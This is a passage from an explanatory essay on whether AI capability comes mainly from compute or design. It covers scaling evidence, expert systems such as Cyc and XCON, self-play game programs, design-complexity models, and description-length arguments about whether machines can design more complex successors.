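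A lower price doesn't prove that a model is smaller. *From AGI to ASI* attributes part of the price decline to competition and to better ways of serving many users at once. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide more direct evidence about size. Epoch AI found that in 2025, the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. Consumer cards did not improve nearly enough in a year to explain this, so most of the gain must have come from better training.

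Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method known as distillation, so the total compute behind the small model exceeds what its own training used. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large training runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running the most capable models is rising 3-fold to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason for longer.

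Compute and design have contributed roughly equally to recent progress. The best ECI score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, according to a dashboard by Globaia. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year. If that rate held throughout, compute grew about 365-fold. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase, this growth would account for 24 to 29 of the 52 points gained. Earlier data from Ho and colleagues suggest a similar split. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that about 0.3 of this would have happened with no growth in compute.

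### The dispute over diminishing returns

If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to a machine's score, each point requires more compute than the last. Sceptics infer that scaling has poor returns and must eventually become unaffordable. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, however, presents compute scaling as the key to AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether exponential growth in effective compute will make capability grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between.

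Part of the disagreement is about units. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI, so each additional ECI point multiplies capability by 2.72. By this definition, 1 per cent more compute raises capability by about 6.5 per cent, and returns look enormous. If capability is measured in ECI points instead, the same data show steeply diminishing returns. Settling the dispute requires a unit that means something outside the index, because the shape of the curve depends on how the vertical axis is scaled.

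One candidate is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with such measurements and found that each equal step in capability multiplied task length by the same factor. Capability accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of task length. Combined with the slope from the LLaMA models, this relationship implies that ten times the training compute lets a model complete tasks about four times as long. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different sets of models. By this measure, returns diminish, since task length grows more slowly than compute, but much less severely than an 11 per cent cut in loss suggests.

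Models may be completing longer tasks only because more money is spent on each one. Redwood Research tested this by excluding results that exceeded various cost limits. Even under the strictest limit, the length of tasks models could complete kept doubling about every three months. One weakness of this test is that, among tasks of the same length, models may succeed mostly on the cheaper ones.

The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to judge. Ord argues that it helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, which costs more every time someone uses the model. By his estimate, developers need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model reason 100 times longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of any given level of capability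 soon falls. But falling costs for existing capabilities do not show that the next one will be affordable.

Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, so hardware growth alone does not explain it.

### Small gains and long tasks

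Another reply to the sceptics is that small gains in accuracy compound over a long task. Akshit Sinha and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Suppose a task fails if any step goes wrong, and a model gets each step right with probability p. It completes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the length that it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p.

At 99 per cent accuracy, n is about 69 steps, and at 99.9 per cent it is about 693. The two models would score less than one point apart on a benchmark of single steps, yet the more accurate one can handle tasks ten times as long.

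Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent means making a tenth as many errors, and the arithmetic of compounding doesn't show how much compute that takes. If errors fell only as fast as the loss in Kaplan's formula, it would take 10²⁰ times the compute, and a tenfold increase in compute would lengthen tasks by only 12 per cent. The estimate of fourfold growth is much higher, which suggests that errors on useful tasks fall faster than average loss on text, but researchers have to measure whether they do.

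The calculation also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately simple task, in which models looked up words in a list and kept a running total of the numbers assigned to them. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. This supports both the hardware claim and the argument about long tasks. But accuracy per step declined as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained some of their own, and using a larger model did not fix this. Letting models reason before each answer reduced the problem.

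Compounding has a weaker effect if accuracy declines during a task. If the error rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by one percentage point every hundred steps, the model has an even chance of completing about 54 steps, compared with 69 at a constant error rate. If both the starting rate and the rise are ten times smaller, it has an even chance of completing about 285 steps, compared with 693. Cutting the error rate tenfold then lets the model complete tasks about five times as long, rather than ten.

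Other departures from independence can help, such as when a model corrects its own mistakes. A model that is 99 per cent accurate on its first attempts but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1 per cent, so it reaches 693 steps with no gain in basic accuracy. Errors may also cluster in a few kinds of step. A model could then finish very long routine tasks but fail whenever a task requires an ability it lacks, and greater accuracy on routine steps would not prevent those failures.

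### Brain size

Comparisons between animals show that counting hardware can mislead when designs differ. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted about 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. Nearly 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, which is important for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has about 5.6 billion neurons, against roughly 16 billion in a person's. Counting only cortical neurons can mislead too, since the long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many as a human. Hall notes that Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than those of modern humans but innovated much more slowly, although he admits that his source on them was already out of date.

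The hardware claim applies to machines that share a design, and comparing brains within one species comes closer to that condition. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found that those with larger brains tended to have higher IQs. The correlation was about 0.24, so differences in brain volume account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in IQ. It does not show that the extra volume causes the higher scores, since health and upbringing could affect both.

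## Does a more elaborate design make a machine more intelligent?

The design claim in premise 1 is that, given equal compute and data, a machine does better on new tasks if it has more interdependent parts that someone had to specify. Many researchers in the 1970s and 1980s worked as if this were true. They interviewed experts, wrote down what the experts knew as rules, and expected a program with more rules to be more capable. Later researchers built game programs that learned for themselves and removed the hand-built parts one by one.

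### Cyc and XCON

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give a computer common sense. His earlier programs had soon run out of interesting things to discover, and he concluded that they had too little knowledge. He planned for his staff to enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff chose what to enter. If a sentence mentions a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the wet head is the horse's, because horses have heads and barns don't. Writers almost never state such facts, so the staff wrote them in formal logic, as generally as they could. For example, it would have taken about a hundred million separate rules to say that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of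 living thing. The staff instead used the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other.

*CYC*, Lenat's report on the project's first decade, counted about a million hand-written statements and 100 person-years of work. By 2023 the project had tens of millions of statements and had taken 2,000 person-years and about $200 million. Around 1990, Lenat expected Cyc to start learning mainly by reading in about 1995. He postponed the date several times, and Cyc never reached that stage.

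The growing store of knowledge also made reasoning slow. Cyc had a general method that could in principle work on any statement, but it took far too long, so the staff added specialised methods for particular kinds of problem. Cyc had 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, including one that only balances chemical equations. Lenat eventually noticed that the general method had run out of time on over a million queries in a row. His team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. In the company's experiments, larger teams of people usually got less done in total.

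Cyc found commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. But *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says it had a lukewarm reception outside the company, possibly because the system was closed. Cyc's developers published no results on standard benchmarks. Lenat and Marcus defend it as a system that can show every step of its reasoning, but they concede that ChatGPT can talk about far more subjects. Cyc is good evidence that a huge amount of hand-built design does not necessarily produce general ability, but weaker evidence that the design caused this lack of ability, since nobody spent 2,000 person-years on a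 simpler alternative for comparison.

XCON had a much narrower aim and achieved it. It was an expert system, a program that solves one kind of problem by applying if–then rules taken from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check computer orders, add missing components and work out where each part should go. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives the savings as $25 million a year.

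Polit's *R1 and Beyond*, a 1984 account from inside DEC, reports that XCON had about 750 rules on delivery in 1980, 1,000 about a year later and 2,500 by the time he wrote. The larger system was far better than the original, which supports the claim that a more elaborate design makes a machine more intelligent within one task, configuring computers. XCON never became able to do anything else. Polit also thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. After seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. New products caused many of the changes, but DEC also found the rules hard enough to change that it developed a new programming language for them.

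### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Board games offer a better test because programs can play each other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in 1997. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), report in *Deep Blue* that its 480 special-purpose chips examined about 126 million positions a second in the match. The chips checked each position for about 8,000 features, and the team set most of the features' values by hand. Grandmasters also prepared a book of openings. An earlier version with fewer chips and fewer features had lost to Kasparov the year before, so the 1997 win doesn't show whether the extra hardware or the extra chess knowledge mattered more.

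The same approach did not work for Go, where each turn offers many more moves and strong players can't fully explain what makes a position good. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned much of this from examples. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes one network that learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to predict who would win. The designers still supplied inputs that described Go tactics and hand-made patterns for quickly playing out the rest of a game.

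AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had no human games, tactical inputs or quick play-outs, and it merged the two networks into one. It learned entirely by self-play, which works as follows:

1. The network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
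2. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 continuations. It looks more often at moves that the network rates highly and that turn out well.
3. The program chooses a move according to how often it explored each one. It plays both sides to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and its estimates come closer to the actual results of the games.
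5. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

The loop works because even a weak network plays better when it looks ahead than when it relies on its first guesses. Training on the search results gives the network some of that strength, so the next search starts from a better one. The opponent improves at the same pace, so the games stay close enough to learn from. The information comes from the rules and a great deal of calculation, not from examples of good play.

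*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) reports results for AlphaZero, which had even less built-in knowledge than AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's designers had built in the fact that a rotated or mirrored Go board is equivalent to the original, which let them turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not use this fact, and its settings were nearly the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

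| Program | Human knowledge supplied | Training | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Rules, about 8,000 chess features, opening book | Mostly tuned by hand | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, Go features and patterns | Several months | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, board symmetry | 3 days, or 40 days for a larger version | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 after 3 days |
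| AlphaZero | Rules | 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 13 days for Go | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against the chess program Stockfish |

AlphaZero trained quickly, but it used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips just to generate its games. This makes it a poor test of the claim about design, because a fair test would give each design equal compute.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had the same architecture and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-made features. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than the self-play network did, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours of training.

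Design still mattered. When DeepMind gave AlphaGo a better kind of network, its Elo rating rose by over 600 points. Merging its two networks, which made the design simpler, added about 600 more. Elo rates players by their results, and a 400-point lead means winning about ten games of Go for each one lost.

Self-play is a limited kind of bootstrapping, and its gains shrank as training went on. The 40-day run passed AlphaGo Lee's rating after about 3 days and Master's after about 21. It gained roughly 60 points a day between those dates, but only about 17 a day over the remaining 19 days. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, but its match result at the end of its nine hours corresponded to a lead of only about 50 points. Ratings probably understate progress at that level because strong chess programs draw most of their games. A fixed game also leaves less to gain as play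 approaches perfection, whereas designing AI systems may have no comparable ceiling.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his view, adding knowledge by hand helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later it holds progress back because it complicates the system and makes extra compute harder to use. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving as computing became cheaper.

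The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human design had not gone away. For example, engineers give many vision networks a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks don't have to learn this from data. People also choose the architecture and assemble the training data.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared conventional vision networks, which have such built-in structure, with transformers, a more general design that assumes much less about images. The transformers did worse when trained on about a million images but better when trained on 300 million. Both Sutton and Brooks can cite this result as support, because the built-in structure substituted for data but lost its advantage when data became plentiful.

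A more elaborate design can also do better with the same amount of compute, as the design claim predicts. David Wu's Go program KataGo learned by self-play like AlphaZero, but with several additions, some of them specific to Go, such as learning to predict which player would own each point on the board. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu reports a 50-fold reduction in computation over comparable methods. Much of the saving came from additions that could work outside Go, and the rest from knowledge of the game. Sutton's lesson concerns progress over decades, as the available compute grows.

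Chess programs have since come to combine learning with elaborate hand-written code. Stockfish's developers added a neural network for judging positions in 2020 and later deleted the hand-written rules it had replaced. They kept an intricate search procedure full of special cases, and Stockfish has dominated computer chess championships since. Its developers accept a change only if it passes tests over thousands of games, whereas Cyc's staff had no comparably quick way to measure whether a new statement made the system more intelligent.

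### Training pipelines in 2020 and now

Language models also contain much less hand-written knowledge than Cyc, but the process that produces them has become more elaborate. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in essentially one stage. The network predicted text from a mixture of five datasets, and people then used the result directly. Even then, engineers first filtered web pages for quality and removed duplicates.

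DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, went through four training stages after pretraining. Its developers first trained it on a few thousand worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then trained it on about 800,000 selected examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks. They also tried a much simpler method, using only reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model, which raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The four-stage version scored 79.8 per cent. The simpler method thus produced most of the gain on this test, and the extra stages served partly to make the model's reasoning readable and improve its answers to other kinds of question.

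Data curation can raise a model's ability without any change to the network. Penedo and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained identical models on equal amounts of web text, in one case using a classifier to select educational pages. The selection raised scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam, from 33 to 37 per cent, and on a set of school science questions from 46 to 57 per cent. The classifier had learned from another language model's ratings, so people set the goal but did not judge each page.

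Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, describes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) how AI systems have also grown by adding components. GPT-4 was a single set of parameters that answered every query, whereas ChatGPT later also needed search, code execution and memory. The parts of a pipeline can also depend on one another in unexpected ways. When Lambert's team trained Tülu 3, a small dataset meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics, which he calls a lucky find.

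By the definition of design complexity, today's pipelines are more complex than those of 2020, because they have more parts to specify and a change to one can alter the effects of the others. Ability has improved greatly over the same period, but compute has grown too, and some of the added parts serve purposes such as safety or a pleasant manner. Some steps have become simpler. In mathematics and programming, for example, an automatic check can replace a separate network trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

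### How interdependent parts slow improvement

An elaborate design might be more capable today but harder to improve tomorrow, which would matter for premise 4 as well. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of this effect, and published the final version in 2011. In their model, a technology has many components, each with a cost, and a change to one component also alters others. Let d be the number of components that each change affects, including the one the designer meant to change. Innovation then works by trial and error:

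1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before. Otherwise, restore the old ones.

After many attempts, the cost follows

cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1, a new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the maximum.

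Suppose γ = 1 and every component costs a tenth of the maximum. If the components are independent, d = 1, and a random change has a 1 in 10 chance of being cheaper. If each change affects three components, their new costs must total less than 0.3, which has a probability of 0.3³/6 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220. Once all the costs have halved, the chances fall to 1 in 20 for independent components and about 1 in 1,800 for groups of three. Each further halving therefore takes twice as many attempts as the last when components are independent, and eight times as many when each change affects three.

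The total number of components does not appear in the exponent. More components delay the start of steady improvement but don't slow its eventual rate. Hardware complexity therefore does little harm in this model, and most of the slowdown comes from design complexity. If some components have more connections than others, the technology improves only as fast as its most constrained component, often with long pauses between large advances.

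McNerney and colleagues note that when γd = 3, costs fall by about 20 per cent with every doubling of attempts. Studies of real industries often find a similar fall with every doubling of production. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't test the theory, because almost any rate would fit some value of γd. The researchers proposed comparing the connections in real designs with each technology's history, but did not do so.

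Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested indirectly whether interactions between parts slow improvement, using 27 technologies that improved by 3 to 65 per cent a year. Detailed maps of components were too scarce, so they used patents. In about 100 highly cited patents for each technology, they counted six word stems, such as "prevent" and "undesir", that often signal a conflict between parts. Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in rates.

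This supports the direction the model predicts more than its exact formula. The words are a noisy measure of interactions, as Basnet and Magee acknowledge. Slow progress could also lead inventors to write more about their problems, so causation might partly run the other way.

The model applies poorly to the inside of a neural network. Random changes to a network's billions of strongly interdependent parameters would almost never help, but training adjusts each parameter in the direction that should reduce the error. McNerney and colleagues expected an intelligent designer to do better than the random one in their model. The pipeline around the network is closer to the model, since developers often have to try a change to the data or rewards to find out what else it affects.

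Designers can also reduce d by dividing a system into modules that rarely affect one another. Basnet and Magee cite research showing that chip designers do this by separating components electrically, whereas designers of high-power machines must accept many more side effects. In *The greater a technology's complexity, the more slowly it improves?*, an online discussion of the model, one participant quoted the economist Robin Hanson's view that minds resemble cities, whose dependent parts are best improved gradually. Another asked how much modular design might reduce the slowdown. It is unknown whether general intelligence can be divided this way, but much of the software used to train it can be.

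### The complexity brake

The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had put money into Cyc, made a broader argument with Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They said that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need to go further. Allen called this the "complexity brake". He expected it to slow progress towards human-level AI because he thought building such AI would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

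Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the brain's design can't be as complicated as its finished wiring. The human genome specifies the whole body in only about 50 million bytes after compression, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. This is a fair argument about description length, but a short description can be very hard to understand or use. For example, language models have failed to predict the rule 30 automaton, whose rule is short.

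Events have also weakened Allen's argument. AI developers have made rapid progress without understanding the brain or most of what their own networks learn, because training removed the need for the theory Allen thought essential. A complexity brake could still apply to training, though, and an early version of the argument did not depend on neuroscience. Brown (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, argued that a machine that keeps enhancing one narrow ability will eventually stall, because its other abilities can't handle the increasingly complex design. He did not expect the stall to be permanent, since progress in one field could resume once the others caught up, and he thought a general rise in intelligence would speed up the whole process.

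### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert applies the brake to current AI. He accepts that models already help to improve their successors, but argues that an intelligence explosion requires a closed loop in which each generation brings larger gains than the last and friction doesn't build up. He gives three reasons to expect that friction will prevent such a loop, so that progress looks more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

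Lambert argues that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can reduce a single measure of error, but a leading model must improve on many measures at once without getting worse at anything else. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He also recalls that automated design of neural networks caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed how he worked.

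Next, extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 300 every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar ideas. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

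If AI makes 90 per cent of the work 10 times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. If it makes that part 100 times faster, the whole job goes 9.2 times faster. However fast that part becomes, the whole job can't go more than 10 times faster.

The last source of friction is that people decide who gets chips and money. Lambert thinks this effect is smaller but lasting. He doubts that companies would give AI systems billions of dollars of compute to run experiments entirely on their own.

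Amdahl's ceiling applies only while the slow part of the work stays the same size. If AI learned to do nine tenths of the remaining work as well, the ceiling would rise from a 10-fold speedup to a 100-fold one. Lambert's forecast therefore depends on whether judgement about research stays hard to automate, which is an empirical question. In 2025 he also took up the common question of why models that had absorbed so much human knowledge had made no discoveries. That doubt has already weakened. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. However, mathematics has clear tests of success, and Lambert is mainly concerned with research that lacks them.

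A reader of his essay objected that models will generate their own training data from mathematics and programming, which offer nearly unlimited checkable problems. That would ease one kind of friction but mostly improve the abilities that are already easiest to train.

A designer's ability can grow along with the complexity of the design. XCON's rules outgrew what its human maintainers could comfortably manage. An AI system that can rewrite a large program in another language could probably maintain many more rules, and might also simplify them. AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo and had fewer parts, so improving a system doesn't necessarily make the next design harder to work on.

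Recent results do not yet show that complexity is slowing progress much. The best ECI scores have risen faster since 2024, even as training pipelines became more elaborate. But companies also spent far more on compute and staff in those years, which could have hidden a growing slowdown from complexity. A linear rise in ECI scores would not necessarily confirm Lambert's forecast either, because it could still mean exponential growth in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

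## Can a machine design something more complex than itself?

Interdependent parts may only slow a designer down, but Premise 3 would fail altogether if a machine could never design anything more complex than itself. Several writers have tried to prove that such a limit exists.

### The argument from description length

One attempted proof uses description length, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. It has two premises and a conclusion:

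- **Output premise:** a program can't write another program whose description length is much greater than its own.
- **Predictor premise:** a program that predicts the world better must have a greater description length.
- **Conclusion:** no program can write one that predicts the world better.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes and answers a version of the argument by the Twitter user atroyn, who defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions from the available information.

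The output premise is true and easy to prove. Suppose program p runs without any input and prints program q. Anyone can then describe q by giving the shortest description of p and adding "run this program and keep what it prints". The added instruction is a short program of c bits, and it is the same for every p. So

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c,

where K stands for description length. If K(p) is a million bits and the instruction takes 200, then q has a description of at most 1,000,200 bits, even if q itself fills a building with disks.

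Small gains don't add up to much over many generations either. If each program writes the next, a description of the nth program needs only the first program, the number n and an instruction to repeat the process n times. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Yampolskiy reports a proof of this kind by Mahoney and infers that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge.

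*Complexity and Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, illustrates the output premise with a simulated tournament. A program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, makes them compete and prints the winner. The winner's description length can't be much greater than the program's, because running the program produces the winner. This holds even though the winner may look far more intricate than its ancestors. A few million random changes to the winner would sharply increase its description length and probably ruin it.

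The limit applies only to a program with no input and no source of true randomness. If the program reads data x, the limit rises to K(p) + K(x) + c. A system that learns from the internet could therefore write a program with a much greater description length than its original code.

### Why a better predictor can have a shorter description

A more intelligent program does not have to be more complex, although Atroyn argued that it must be because it captures more of the world's complexity. *Contra Anton* replies that a predictor's description length is the length of the shortest program with exactly its behaviour, including its mistakes. An ideal reasoner that starts from simple assumptions and updates them correctly has a short description. A muddled reasoner may need a longer one, because it may go wrong in a different way for each set of observations and a full description must include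 all those errors.

A commenter on the post gives the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. One program stores a hundred measurements of the ball's path and draws straight lines between them. Another calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. If the last ten binary digits of each height and distance are random measurement error, the first program contains 2,000 bits of error that no short program could reproduce. The second needs only five numbers and a formula, and it predicts better.

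Another commenter defends atroyn by assuming that the first program is the shortest that reaches its level of accuracy. Any more accurate program must then be at least as long, since it also reaches that level. This is correct, but very few programs are the shortest at their level of accuracy. An AI system that people wrote or trained probably isn't, so it could have a successor that is both shorter and better. Yampolskiy makes a similar assumption when he asks whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system".

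Description length also ignores running time. A program that does the same job a thousand times faster is better, but its description need not be longer. As an extreme case, Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, given unlimited computing power. Civilisations arise in it, build computers and study mathematics for trillions of years. Together with everything else in that universe, they have a description length of about 400 bits. The person who wrote the program has a far greater description length, because specifying one particular brain takes much more information. By this measure, the person is more complex than the civilisations, despite being no better at mathematics.

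Yampolskiy also gives an argument that doesn't use description length. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of what the original program did, so the original could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption that it couldn't.

This argument uses "can't" in two senses. If the word covers everything the program might ever do, including building a successor, the assumption that it can't solve the problem was false. If it means that the program can't solve the problem in its present form within a week, a successor that solves it in an hour doesn't contradict that. Yudkowsky compares this kind of reasoning to the claim that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

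### Legg's theorem

A restricted version of the predictor premise is true. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor reads the bits so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. Legg proved that, even with unlimited time, memory and data, a predictor that can learn every sequence of description length up to n must itself have a description length of about n or more.

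The proof builds a sequence that defeats a given predictor p:

1. Ask p for its first guess, and make the first bit the opposite.
2. Show p that bit, ask for its next guess, and again write the opposite.
3. Continue forever. By construction, p gets every bit wrong.
4. A program that generates this sequence needs only p and a short loop that reverses its guesses. The sequence's description length is therefore at most K(p) + c.
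5. If p can learn every sequence of description length up to n, this one must be longer than n, because p never learns it.
6. So n is less than K(p) + c, which means that K(p) is greater than n − c.

For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit gets every bit of 101010… wrong, even though the pattern is easy to continue. Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because each bit of the sequence can be whichever one the predictor is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than a coin flip.

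Legg also showed that a predictor of about this size exists. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs stop producing bits, and no general method can identify them all in advance. The predictor therefore stores the number of programs that never stop producing bits, and waits until that many have produced enough output. Storing this number takes slightly more than n bits, or about 1,021 bits when n is 1,000.

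Legg's theorem and the output premise together prove that one kind of self-improvement is impossible. If the constants are small, a sealed program of 1,000 bits can't output a predictor that learns every sequence with a description of up to 2,000 bits, because such a predictor would itself need a description of about 2,000 bits.

A long description is necessary for this kind of universal prediction, but it doesn't guarantee intelligence. Yudkowsky discusses a similar result about the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. A solver that is right about every program up to a certain size must itself be about that size. Adding random bits would make a solver more complex without helping it handle larger programs, so people are wrong to infer that greater complexity is enough. The theorem sets an upper limit on the size of the programs a solver can handle,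 and Yudkowsky expects real solvers to fall far below it. He would be astonished if a machine with 500 internal states could solve the problem for all machines with up to 50.

Outside information doesn't easily overcome the limit either. Even if a light in the sky flashed correct answers to the halting problem, a program without that mathematical ability couldn't verify them. It would have to start with the assumption that the light was reliable, and that assumption would have to happen to be true.

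### Why the theorem matters less in practice

Very simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a billion random bits followed by endless 0s. It makes about half a billion mistakes first, but Legg's definition of learning allows any finite number. A slightly more capable program can learn any repeating pattern, even if the repeated block is a million random bits. The program is short, and it gets the million bits by reading the sequence.

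The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to generate, apart from some early bits. After reading n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first one whose output matches the bits read. After 100 bits, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. A short program can therefore be an extremely general predictor, but this one is far too slow to use. Making it faster would not necessarily require a longer program.

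Legg notes that the theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time. For any real predictor, there is a sequence that defeats it and takes little more computation to generate than the predictor's own guesses. But generating that sequence depends on simulating that particular predictor. An opponent in a game or a market might try to do this, but the weather doesn't depend on the program used to forecast it.

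Legg also concluded that sufficiently powerful predictors can't be proved to work, even though they exist. A program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that a particular predictor learns every sequence of description length up to n, and then print that predictor. The program would be short, because it needs only the rules of proof and n. By the output premise, it can't print anything with a description length near n once n is large. So no such proof exists beyond some value of n, which Legg estimates at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of mathematical system and reference machine.

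He concludes that research on very general predictors must eventually rely mainly on experiments. A machine that accepted only successors it had proved to be universal predictors would get stuck at this point. It could avoid this by training and testing its successors instead, but then it would have no proof that they were universal.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Von Neumann approached premise 3 by asking how a machine could build another. In his 1949 lectures, he began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and that a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it as well as instructions for building it. This suggested that machines can only make machines simpler than themselves, which seemed to conflict with the fact that living things have evolved from much simpler ancestors.

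His solution was a machine that floats among loose parts and has three units:

- A, a constructor, builds any machine from a coded description.
- B, a copier, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- C, a controller, tells A and B when to act.

Given a description of a machine X, the controller first has B make two copies of the description. It then has A build X from one copy, which A uses up. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases them. If X is the combination A + B + C, the machine has reproduced itself, along with the description that its offspring needs to do the same.

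This design avoids an endless regress. If a machine's description had to include a description of itself, that second description would have to include a third, and so on. Von Neumann's machine instead uses a single description in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it.

The offspring can also have more parts than its parent. Suppose the parent carries a description of A, B, C and a further device D, which the parent itself lacks. It then builds a machine that includes D and gives it the full description. The offspring has more complex hardware than its parent, but its description is the same length because the parent already carried D's description, which von Neumann considered as complex as D itself.

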